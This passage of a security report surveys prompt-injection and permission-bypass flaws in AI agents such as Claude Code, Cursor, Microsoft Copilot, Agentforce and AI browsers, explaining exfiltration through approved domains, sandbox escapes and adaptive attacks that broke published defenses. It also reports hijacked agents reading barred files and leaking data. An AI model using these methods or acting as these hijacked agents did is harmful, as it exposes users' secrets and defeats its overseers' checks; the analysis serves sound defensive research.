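|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2.111 | CVE-2025-54794, August 2025 | Another folder whose path began the same way as the permitted one | Independent; earliest path flaw here |
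| 1.0.4 | CVE-2025-55284, August 2025 | Exempt commands that could read a file and send it out | Independent |
| 1.0.20 | CVE-2025-54795, August 2025 | A hostile command behind an exempt one | Earliest parsing flaw here |
| **1.0.93** | CVE-2025-66032, December 2025 | The eight gaps above | Variants if the flaw is judging commands by their text |
| 1.0.105 | CVE-2025-58764, September 2025 | A hostile use of the search program ripgrep | Probable variant, since ripgrep was among the eight |
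| 1.0.120 | CVE-2025-59829, October 2025 | A link to a file that the user had put off limits | Independent |
| 2.0.31 | CVE-2025-64755, November 2025 | Editing instructions that made sed write a file | Variant of the sed bypass among the eight |
| 2.0.55 | CVE-2026-25723, February 2026 | A file written by sed using text from another program | Probable variant of the previous flaw |
| 2.0.57 | CVE-2026-25722, February 2026 | A move into a protected folder before writing | Apparently independent |
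| 2.0.72 | CVE-2026-24887, February 2026 | A hostile use of the file-search program find | Unclear |
| 2.0.74 | CVE-2026-24053, February 2026 | A way of writing files in Zsh, a different shell | Variant only under the broad definition |
| 2.1.7 | CVE-2026-25724, February 2026 | A link to a file that the user had put off limits | Variant or regression; unclear which |

sed provides the clearest series. RyotaK used its ability to run commands and Chester its ability to write files, and a few months later another advisory described file writing when sed received text from a second program. Chester's own demonstration had combined the same two programs, so his report may have led to an incomplete patch. The later flaw could also be a separate mistake, because it required a setting that accepts file edits automatically. Chester had recommended that other researchers look at the new sed checks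 in 2.0.31.

The two advisories about links are even more alike. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file, and Claude Code applied the user's prohibition to the file itself but not to links to it. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.120 and again in 2.1.7. Either the first fix missed a case or a later change undid it (a regression). Such questions are often hard to settle because records can lack the version that introduced a flaw. OSV's *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh* (2026), the record for the folder-change flaw, marks that version as unknown and counts every version before the fix as affected.

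The cause of the flaw involving find is unclear for a different reason. Chester's copy of the checks shows that version 2.0.25 still used a blocklist of forbidden options for find, so Anthropic had not switched every program to an allowlist. That blocklist may have caused the February 2026 flaw, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) attributes it only to an error in command parsing. The ripgrep advisory is equally brief, so it is unclear whether Anthropic missed part of RyotaK's finding or someone found a new gap in the same check.

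Two of the independent flaws did not involve misinterpreting a command. In CVE-2025-55284, the exempt commands worked as intended, but Anthropic had exempted too many, and an allowlist gives no protection against a harmful command that is on it. In CVE-2026-25722, the check failed to account for an earlier step that had moved the shell into a protected folder, so a write that looked harmless reached a sensitive file.

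How many entries count as variants depends on how broadly the flaw is defined. If it is a mistake in the rule for one program, only the sed, ripgrep and link flaws seem to repeat. If it is the practice of judging a command from its text, RyotaK's bypasses and most of the later command flaws, including the one in Zsh, are variants of CVE-2025-54795. The broad definition is more useful for choosing a fix, because even a perfect rule for sed doesn't prevent flaws involving other programs or shells.

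The allowlist seems to have helped. No later advisory in the table clearly involves a forgotten or abbreviated option, though the advisories for find and ripgrep are too vague to rule it out. The later flaws that researchers explained in detail come from languages built into programs, other shells and the file system, which a list of safe options could not cover.

### The same mistake in other checks

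Variant analysis, which means searching for the same mistake elsewhere in the code after fixing one flaw, might have exposed some flaws in other features sooner. The first path flaw arose because Claude Code compared only the beginning of a folder's path, so a different folder whose path began the same way could pass. Claude Code used the same kind of comparison to check whether a website was trusted, so an attacker could register a longer domain that began with a trusted one, and Claude Code would open it without asking. Anthropic fixed the path check in version 0.2.111 and the website check in 1.0.111.

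Another group of flaws let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. Anthropic received three such reports between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project settings file during startup, and an attacker could put a command in that file. Each fix made Claude Code wait until the user had agreed before reading project settings. But in March 2026 stack.watch listed another case in which Claude Code used a project's settings too early, which let an attacker skip the trust question.

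Protection can also cover one tool and miss another that reaches the same data. Microsoft (2026) found that the version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub could expose secret keys when it processed hostile text, such as text in a bug report. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, Claude Code protected secrets by removing them from the environment in which it ran commands, but its file-reading tool did not use that environment. Anthropic fixed this in May 2026, six days after the report, by always blocking the tool from reading certain system files.

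### Cursor's protected files

Cursor keeps a configuration file for the outside tools its agent can use. The file can name programs for Cursor to start, so anyone who can edit it can run code on the user's computer. According to SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor*, CVE-2025-54135 existed because Cursor let its agent create this file without approval. The firm Aim Labs found that Cursor also acted on a suggested edit before the user could reject it. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.

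Cursor versions up to 1.6.23 had a gap in the protection of the same file. NVD's *CVE-2025-59944 Detail* (2025), the US government's record of the flaw, explains that Cursor's check of the file's name was case-sensitive. Many computers treat capital and lowercase letters in file names as the same, so a hijacked agent could change the capitalization to get past the check and still open the protected file. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7.

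The second flaw is a variant of the first in that hostile text could again change a sensitive file without approval. It may also show that the fix in 1.3 was incomplete, but neither account establishes that Cursor added the faulty name check in that version. Electron's link blocklist had failed in 2018 because of capital letters, so this kind of mistake was already known. Converting names to one standard form before comparing them closes this gap for every capitalization.

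Cursor also let users list commands that its agent could not run automatically. The firm Backslash found four ways around that blocklist, and Cursor addressed the problem in version 1.3. Another flaw, CVE-2025-54136, let an attacker replace a configuration the user had already approved with a malicious one, without triggering a new warning.

### Confining the agent through the operating system

A text check has to predict what a command will do, but the operating system doesn't, because a program must go through it to open a file or make a network connection. By that point, the shell has processed any quotation marks and variables, and the program has interpreted its options. The operating system can then block changes to files outside the project, however the attacker worded the command.

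Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that works this way. It uses existing features of Linux and macOS to apply two limits, which also cover any program that a command starts:

- Commands can change files only inside the working folder.
- Network traffic can leave only through a separate program, which checks the destination against a list of approved sites and asks the user about new ones.

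Anthropic argues that the sandbox's network and file limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any private file it could read. If it could change files anywhere, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Chester's exploit wrote to a startup file outside the project, so the sandbox would have blocked the write even though the text check had approved it. Most of RyotaK's bypasses could still have started an unexpected program, but that program would have run under the sandbox's limits. The program could have damaged the project, including code that the developer might later run or send to customers.

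Anthropic reports that in its own use, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%. Developers might read the remaining requests more carefully, but the figure measures convenience, and Anthropic did not publish a matching figure for attacks stopped.

A phishing exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 gives some evidence that the limits are necessary. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine work but included a step to send out cloud passwords. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a detector would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have helped. The exercise used a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

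Commands can also run without the sandbox's limits. A part of Claude Code that runs outside the sandbox decides, for each command, whether to apply them. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user could get that part to run a command unrestricted.

When it introduced the sandbox, Anthropic wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". Two later fixes closed ways out through files:

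- Before version 2.1.2, the Linux sandbox did not protect one of the project's settings files if the file did not exist yet. Code inside the sandbox could create it and add commands that would run without restrictions the next time Claude Code started.
- Before version 2.1.64, a command inside the sandbox could create a link to a folder outside the project. Claude Code itself ran outside the sandbox, and it could then follow the link and write there without asking.

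Researchers also reported flaws in the sandbox's network rules, which Anthropic fixed. The operating system enforced the rules it was given, but Anthropic still had to choose the right ones. In May 2026 Anthropic concluded that the standard isolation tools had held up across its products and that the failures were in the parts it had built around them. The two file flaws are consistent with that conclusion, because both depended on what Claude Code did with files after a sandboxed command had created them.

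### What the number of advisories can show

stack.watch lists 12 Claude Code advisories for 2025 and 17 for roughly the first half of 2026. Another tally, RadicalNotion.AI's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities*, counts 34 since 2025. These figures don't show that Claude Code became less safe, or that its fixes failed.

Advisories aren't a consistent unit for counting flaws. RyotaK's eight bypasses count once, while the two nearly identical link flaws count twice. stack.watch's count also includes flaws in Claude's desktop app. Some fixes are never counted. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* reports that Anthropic fixed one sandbox bypass in March 2026 without assigning a CVE number or mentioning it in the release notes. Others are counted in a later year, such as the website-check flaw, which counts toward 2026 although Anthropic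 had released the fix by early October 2025.

The count also depends on how many people are looking, as it does with reports of broken open-source patches. Claude Code gained users and features during this period, and each published bypass gave researchers a place to start. Chester began with Elad Beber's *InversePrompt*, which describes the two flaws that Beber, of the firm Cymulate, had reported.

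None of the 34 flaws is on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to have exploited, and only three have a known public exploit. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a theft from one developer's laptop is easy to miss.

To tell whether the supply of flaws is shrinking, researchers would need to know when each one entered the code, which Ozment and Schechter traced in their OpenBSD study. Most Claude Code advisories give only the version that fixed the flaw. The advisory for CVE-2026-40068, which let a malicious project pass as a folder the user already trusted, also gives the affected versions, 2.1.63 through 2.1.83. Anthropic therefore introduced this way around the trust question well after it fixed the earlier ones.

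## Leaks through approved domains in several companies' products

Claude Code's sandbox lets a command contact only the sites on an approved list, and many other AI products have a similar limit. In 2025 and 2026, researchers got data past such lists in products from Microsoft, Salesforce, Google, Superhuman and Anthropic. The weakness was much the same each time, but each company had to fix its own product, and a fix in one product often left the company's other products exposed. Nearly all of these were demonstrations by researchers, not thefts from real users.

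### Why an approved domain can still leak data

A web page can use a Content Security Policy to list the domains from which the browser may load images and other material. If a hijacked assistant writes an image address on any other domain, the browser blocks the request. Agents that browse the web or run commands often have a similar list for their own traffic.

These lists are allowlists of whole domains, and their safety depends on whether an outsider can read what the agent sends to those domains. Suppose the inbox assistant may contact only its maker's website and a popular survey service. The bakery can open a free survey account, create a form and tell the assistant to enter the lunch orders in it. The request goes to an approved domain, and the bakery can read the orders in its survey results.

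An approved site can also pass data on to an attacker. Some services fetch any web address they are given, for example to show a preview of a link. A hijacked agent can put private data into an address on the attacker's site and ask such a service to fetch it. The service's request then delivers the data to the attacker, even though the agent contacted only an approved site.

None of this was new, since ChatGPT's first link check had also trusted a storage service that was open to anyone.

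### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and Teams chats and adding what it finds to the model's input. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot with one email. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the victim only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, without opening the email or clicking on anything.

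Aim Labs made this more likely by writing a long email with many sections. Each section repeated the same instructions under a heading about a common office subject, such as taking leave. Copilot could then retrieve part of the email when a user asked about any of those subjects.

Four protections stood in the way.

| Protection | Purpose | Gap that Aim Labs used |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection classifier | Keep hostile instructions away from the model | The email seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
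| Link and image removal | Take outside addresses out of Copilot's answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing them, with the address on a separate line |
| Content Security Policy | Stop the browser from loading images from unapproved domains | A Teams service on an approved domain would fetch outside addresses |
| Source references | Show the user which material Copilot had used | The email told its reader not to mention it, for compliance reasons |

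Aim Labs needed several tries to get past the Content Security Policy. Its first version of the attack required the victim to click a link. Images loaded without a click, but the browser blocked any from the attacker's site. The researchers then found a SharePoint service that fetched outside addresses, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The Teams service had no such requirement. If Microsoft had blocked only the SharePoint service, the attack would still have worked through Teams.

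The gaps in the classifier and the source references came from how the model handles ordinary English, so they are hard to close completely. Ravia adds that training a good classifier takes many examples of real attacks, which are scarce. The other two gaps were conventional software flaws, which Microsoft could fix by making its filter recognize every link format that Copilot's page displays and by stopping the Teams service from fetching addresses for Copilot.

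Ravia proposes checking for what he calls an "LLM scope violation" instead of suspicious wording. Here, an email from outside the company told the model to find the most sensitive information in the rest of its input. He compares coining the term to naming a specific kind of memory error, which helped programmers build a defense against that error. A check based on this idea could stop reworded versions of the attack. It might also block useful work, because an outside email, such as a customer's question about a late order, can be a legitimate reason for an assistant to look up internal records. Aim sells a product based on the idea, and Ravia gives no figures for how well it works.

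### Microsoft's fix and a second leak through Bing

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that Copilot now removes embedded images and the less common link format from outside material it receives, and that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to limit Copilot's use of outside messages. They worked only from public information and did not reproduce the attack. Neither they nor Ravia mention a change to the Teams service or a review of the other approved domains.

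Reddy and Gujral recommend approving only a company's own domains. That would not have stopped EchoLeak, which used a Teams domain that Microsoft owns. They also advise against wildcards, which approve everything under a domain. This advice is more relevant because Microsoft had approved every address under the Teams domain, when Copilot probably needed only a few.

In June 2026, another security firm, Varonis, showed that Copilot could still leak data through an approved domain. The attack described in *SearchLeak* (2026) started with a link to Microsoft's own website containing a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and wrote an image address containing an email's title, which might include a login code. Microsoft's protection turned such images into plain text, but only after Copilot had finished its answer. By then the browser, which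 displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image.

The image request went to Bing, which was on the approved list. Bing's image search servers then fetched the attacker's address, as the Teams service had done in EchoLeak. Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) critical and fixed it.

If the underlying flaw is an approved domain that fetches outside addresses, SearchLeak is a variant of EchoLeak, and the 2025 fix was an incomplete patch. Ravia had published the list of approved domains, which had 29 distinct entries, including all of Bing. Microsoft could have found SearchLeak through variant analysis, by checking each entry for services that fetch outside addresses, though 11 entries were wildcards that might each cover many services. Varonis now recommends this check to security teams.

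SearchLeak was somewhat harder to carry out than EchoLeak because the victim had to click a link. But because the attack entered through that link, changes to how Copilot handled incoming email did not protect against it. Varonis had already used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack called Reprompt, and was surprised that it worked in the business version too.

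Microsoft 365 Copilot also had a leak before EchoLeak. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), researchers found in February 2024 that a hostile email could make Copilot search the victim's inbox and use invisible characters to hide what it found in a link. The data leaked only if the victim clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon responded to a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying any links. This fix was blunter, but it blocked leaks through links to every domain, however the links were written.

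### The same weakness in other products

In the following cases, the attacker's data went to a destination that the product had approved.

| Product | Made public | Approved destination | How an attacker could read the data | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | September 2025 | A domain whose registration had expired | Register the domain and read its logs | Salesforce recovered the domain and limited agents' output to trusted addresses |
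| Google Antigravity | November 2025 | webhook.site | Create an address there and view every request to it | None reported; Google warned users about the risk |
| Superhuman | January 2026 | docs.google.com | Create a Google Form and read the responses | Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features, then released patches |
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Anthropic's own API | Have the agent upload files to the attacker's account | Anthropic said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine |

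Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. In the ForcedLeak attack, the firm Noma hid instructions in a web form that businesses use to collect inquiries from potential customers. When an employee asked the agent about the inquiry, the agent also followed the hidden instructions and sent customer data out in an image request (The Hacker News, 2025).

Salesforce recovered the expired domain, which was a point fix, and also introduced a broader rule against sending output to untrusted addresses. It enforced that rule on September 8, six weeks after Noma's report, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The rule's protection depends on which addresses customers approve. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Salesforce told customers to add any outside sites their agents need, such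 as feedback forms on Google's form service. A customer who approves that whole service may also be approving forms created by an attacker.

*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security firm PromptArmor, explains that a web address can contain the answers to a Google Form, and that requesting the address submits them. Superhuman's email assistant could therefore submit a form by displaying what looked like an image. PromptArmor extracted parts of more than 40 emails in a single answer.

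PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night, and Superhuman turned off the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first patch on Tuesday. But the approved list had covered only images in the email assistant. The assistant's web search could open any address, and two related products, Superhuman Go and Grammarly's document editor, loaded images from any site. Superhuman released further patches on December 18 and January 11.

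The Google Forms method later worked on OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that had recently gained features for everyday office work. On April 21, 2026, PromptArmor reported that a hostile email could make Codex submit the contents of other emails to a form. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* says OpenAI has fixed this, but does not say whether Codex had a list of approved domains. Codex probably did not apply ChatGPT's public-index rule to images, since that rule would have blocked the form's address.

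Antigravity, Google's code editor, had a list of approved domains for its browsing tool that included webhook.site by default. That site records incoming requests and shows them to whoever set up the address. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a web page with instructions in tiny text that got the agent to collect passwords and pieces of code and send them there. The editor's settings barred the agent from reading the password file, but it read the file with a terminal command. Removing webhook.site from the list would not have stopped every leak, because PromptArmor found three more that did not need the browsing tool.

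Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only certain domains. One was Anthropic's own API, which programs use to reach Claude and which also accepts file uploads. Willison explains that the attacker's instructions included a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account, so the agent uploaded the victim's files there. Anthropic could hardly block its own API, so it would need to stop the leak by checking whose account each upload goes to.

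PromptArmor published this attack two days after Anthropic released Cowork. Its report, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, attributes the attack to a known flaw in Claude's coding environment that Anthropic had not fixed. Researchers had found that flaw in October 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), and Anthropic had advised users not to give the agent access to sensitive files. That advice is hard to follow in a product meant to work with people's own files. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk in Cowork and was updating its virtual machine, the isolated system the agent runs in.

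### Copilot Studio and Copilot Cowork

Two other Microsoft products had leaks that partly resemble EchoLeak. One was Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. On November 24, 2025, the firm Capsule Security reported a flaw in how those agents handled forms submitted through SharePoint. Claw Times reports that Microsoft patched it on January 15, 2026, as CVE-2026-21520. As with EchoLeak, the most basic cause was that the agent treated an outsider's text as instructions. Neither the Claw Times report nor the public CVE record connects the flaw to an approved domain, so it is weak evidence that Microsoft had left open the route EchoLeak used to send data out. Claw Times also reports, secondhand, that data could still leak after the patch.

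Capsule found a similar flaw in Agentforce. Salesforce replied that it had "remediated the specific scenario described", which sounds like a fix for one exploit, but it also began requiring a person's confirmation by default for actions involving email. The second change should help against other wordings of the attack if people read what they are confirming.

Copilot Studio had needed an earlier fix too. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack, first reported in February 2025, in which a hostile email made a customer service agent leak data without anyone clicking. Microsoft fixed it within two months but did not explain how, so Zenity tested the agent again. In the version republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, Zenity says the fix seemed to be mainly a classifier that blocked the specific text Zenity had used. Zenity inferred this without inside knowledge of the fix, but if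 it is right, the fix would have done little to stop differently worded hostile text in a SharePoint form.

Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, could leak data through messages to the user's own inbox. Willison reported in May 2026 that the agent could send these messages without approval, presumably because a message to oneself seems harmless. They could contain images from outside sites, which loaded when the user opened the message. An attacker could use the image addresses to steal download links for the user's OneDrive files, then download the files without signing in.

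As in EchoLeak, the data left in an image request. But the Copilot Cowork leak did not need an approved domain to forward the request, because the inbox loaded images from outside sites directly. Even a perfect list of approved domains on Copilot's own page would not have prevented the leak. Microsoft would have had to treat the inbox as one of the routes through which the agent could send data out.

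### BioShocking

Companies also respond differently to the same report. In June 2026, the security firm LayerX published BioShocking, an attack that had worked on five AI browsers and on Claude's extension for Chrome.

The attack was a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once an agent had learned that the game had its own rules, the page's next instruction was to open another address and copy some text. That address led to the victim's private code repository at work, where the victim was already signed in. All six agents copied the login details stored there and gave them to the game. LayerX used a test file, so no real passwords leaked.

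| Product | Reported | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | October 30, 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet (Perplexity) | October 20, 2025 | Report closed or ignored |
| Fellou | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Claude extension (Anthropic) | January 26, 2026 | Patch failed |

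One page fooled all six products, and eight months after the first reports, LayerX counted one working fix. OpenAI's fix protected only Atlas users. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* concludes that most of the browsers may still be vulnerable.

LayerX, which sells browser security products, is the only source for these outcomes. It doesn't explain what OpenAI changed or how LayerX found that Anthropic's patch had failed. OpenAI may have blocked only this puzzle, or it may have made Atlas resistant to any page that invents its own rules. Anthropic's patch may have failed against the original page or only against a new version. LayerX also doesn't say how many times it ran the attack on each product, so the results don't show which one was most vulnerable.

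LayerX recommends that agents ask the user before they read anything on a site where the user is signed in. This check would work regardless of the pretext on the page.

### Signs of real attacks

Researchers demonstrated the leaks above to show what an attacker could do, and there is little evidence that anyone has used them against real victims. However, OpenAI has reported that attackers use prompt injection outside the laboratory.

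Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper notes that ShadowLeak, the attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, was not evidence of a campaign against real victims. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers, which is a stronger claim because an attack can succeed without anyone detecting it.

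These leaks would be particularly hard to detect. In EchoLeak, the victim would have seen something like a broken image, with no mention of the hostile email. The approved list lets data out through sites that nobody considers suspicious, so in the Superhuman attack, a company watching its own network would have seen a connection to Google, which most office computers make all day. Microsoft could investigate EchoLeak and SearchLeak more easily than its customers could, because its own services forwarded the data, but only if it kept suitable logs.

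MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation of the Copilot Studio flaw as "none" within two days of the flaw's publication. That assessment is reasonable evidence of what was known at the time, but it came too early to show much about what attackers did later.

Researchers have reused published techniques. PromptArmor used a Google Form as the exit channel in attacks on Superhuman and then Codex, and Varonis used its link as the entry point in attacks on one version of Copilot and then another. A criminal could copy the published methods just as easily, as attackers have done for years with ordinary software flaws.

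### What the public record leaves out

The CVE catalogue covers only some of these leaks. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and Capsule's Copilot Studio flaw have CVE numbers, but PromptArmor's accounts of Superhuman, Codex and Antigravity give none, and neither does LayerX's account of BioShocking. Microsoft stands out in the catalogue partly because it assigned numbers, so using the catalogue to compare companies could overstate Microsoft's trouble with prompt injection relative to the others.

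A CVE number also doesn't guarantee a useful description. The Copilot Studio flaw is recorded as a command injection flaw that could let an attacker view sensitive information over a network. The record contains no mention of prompt injection, SharePoint forms or how the data got out, so a search of the catalogue for prompt injection could easily miss it. It also has no version numbers, because Microsoft runs the service itself, so outsiders can't tell when the flaw entered the product.

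Severity scores are inconsistent too. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5. Both scores were for a flaw that an attacker could exploit over a network without an account or any action by the victim.

Some flaws go unfixed because the company already considers them known. Google's known issues for Antigravity's browser agent include data theft and code execution through prompt injection. Willison notes that reports about them don't qualify for a reward, although Google says it is working on fixes. PromptArmor did not report its Antigravity findings because Google had indicated that it knew of the risk. Another researcher reported to Google that Antigravity could leak data through images, and said Google had classified this as intended behavior.

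Cursor gave a similar answer in 2025. Zenity had shown that a hostile customer support ticket could make the code editor leak a secret key. Cursor called it "a known issue" and advised users to connect only tools that read trusted content.

A list of known issues has some value because users can learn about the risks and researchers can see which problems the company already knows about. But it also makes the company's progress hard to judge. If researchers stop reporting new ways to exploit a listed flaw, the number of reports falls even though the product is no safer. When the company releases a fix, it may also have few recent examples to test the fix on.

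## Defenses tested against attackers who adapt

Google did not publish the tests of its Gemini fixes, but researchers have published tests of many other defenses. Their results depend heavily on whether the attack stays the same or adapts to the defense.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A tester writes a static attack in advance and uses it unchanged against every defense. If the tester revises the attack after seeing how the defense behaves, it is an adaptive attack. In the inbox example, a static test would send the bakery's original newsletter to every mail filter, while an adaptive test would let the bakery learn that its newsletter had failed, rewrite it and try again.

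Many static results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four agents, for banking, workplace messaging, travel and office work, and gives them 97 ordinary tasks. Each of its 629 tests pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's goal, such as leaking private information, and places the attacker's text where the agent will read it. AgentDojo then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's action took place.

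AgentDojo comes with a few ready-made attacks that use stock openings, such as a fake system message. A filter can learn to recognize those openings without learning to recognize injections in general. The model may also resist these old attacks without any defense. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense installed, so any defense added to that model would look nearly perfect.

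### Twelve defenses and three kinds of automated attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defenses. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defenses target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules.

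| Family | What the defense does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds wording that keeps the model on the user's task or away from harmful answers | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 95% or more; RPO, 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | StruQ and Circuit Breakers, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | Has a separate model flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 90% or more; PIGuard, 71% |
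| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden test that an injection should disturb | Data Sentinel, every case; MELON, 76% to 95% |

These percentages are the share of test scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded when allowed many attempts, not the chance that a single attempt works.

For most of the defenses, Nasr and colleagues used an automated search. One language model wrote new versions of an attack, the researchers' software tried them on the defended agent, and a second model rated the results from 1 to 10. The first model then tried to improve the most promising versions. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, although it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Against four other defenses, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacking model itself based on which attacks succeed. Against RPO, they also tried a method that requires access to the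 model's internal calculations.

Nasr and colleagues also had people attack the defenses in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it handled their text, then revise the text and submit it again.

Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks on these defenses succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded in more than 95% of scenarios. The contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Repeating the user's request does little to stop an attacker who presents the malicious action as a necessary step in fulfilling that request.

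Neither defense contributed much to the low static rates. The 1% rate was measured on a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections. Static attacks on that model succeeded only 5% of the time with no added defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 30% to 28%.

The adaptive results also vary by model. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defense, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting may have helped that model. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this.

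The defense MELON was easier to break when attackers knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction for that action probably came from the outside text. A search for attacks that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios. A search that used full knowledge of it succeeded in 95%, by writing instructions that took effect only in the first run.

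Human attackers did better than the search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the contestants as a group broke all 29 and the search broke 69%. The comparison favors the group because many people tried independently and only one had to succeed. But the best individual who attempted all 29 also beat the search, breaking 75%.

Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside text. Attacks on these defenses would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, because the attacker's text arrives too late to add an action. The results therefore don't show that every kind of defense fails. However, committing to a plan in advance also prevents the agent from doing some useful tasks.

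### A filter that never leaked

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. The attacker talked to a chatbot directly and tried to extract three secrets, such as an access code, from the developer's instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro played both the attacker and the chatbot, with its built-in safety filters turned off. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and used the best ones to write the next ten.

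Four of the defenses relied on the chatbot to protect itself, for example by telling it never to reveal credentials. All four failed almost completely between rounds 49 and 277. A filter on the attacker's messages failed sooner, at round 39. The attacker learned almost nothing for many rounds and then got nearly everything in a single answer, so a test that stopped after 25 rounds would have made most of these defenses look strong.

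Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks against an output filter, which was ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from the developer's instructions. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would total 30,000, so the published figure may cover only one of the two configurations that used the filter.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the filter and the researchers' software both looked for leaks by searching for exact text. If the chatbot had reworded a secret or spelled it out one character at a time, the filter would have missed it and the software would not have counted a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

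Their claim that every self-protecting model eventually broke also needs a qualification. When they combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but even the worst leak scored too low to contain a whole secret. Several weak defenses together did much better than any of them alone, at least over 5,000 attempts.

Deep and colleagues also tested three models with only their normal safety settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But each model was attacking itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a worse attacker.

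### Why actions are harder to check than secrets

The output filter can miss reworded text, but its task is still easier than that of most defenses for agents. The developer knows the secrets in advance, so a program can compare each answer with a short list of them. An attacker can persuade the model to say almost anything, but persuasion doesn't affect the comparison.

Nobody can write a similar list of harmful actions, because whether an action is harmful can depend on what the user wanted. Sending the office's lunch orders to the bakery is right if the user asked the inbox assistant to order lunch, but it is a leak if the instruction came from the bakery's newsletter. The data and the destination are the same in both cases, so a program can't distinguish them by checking only those.

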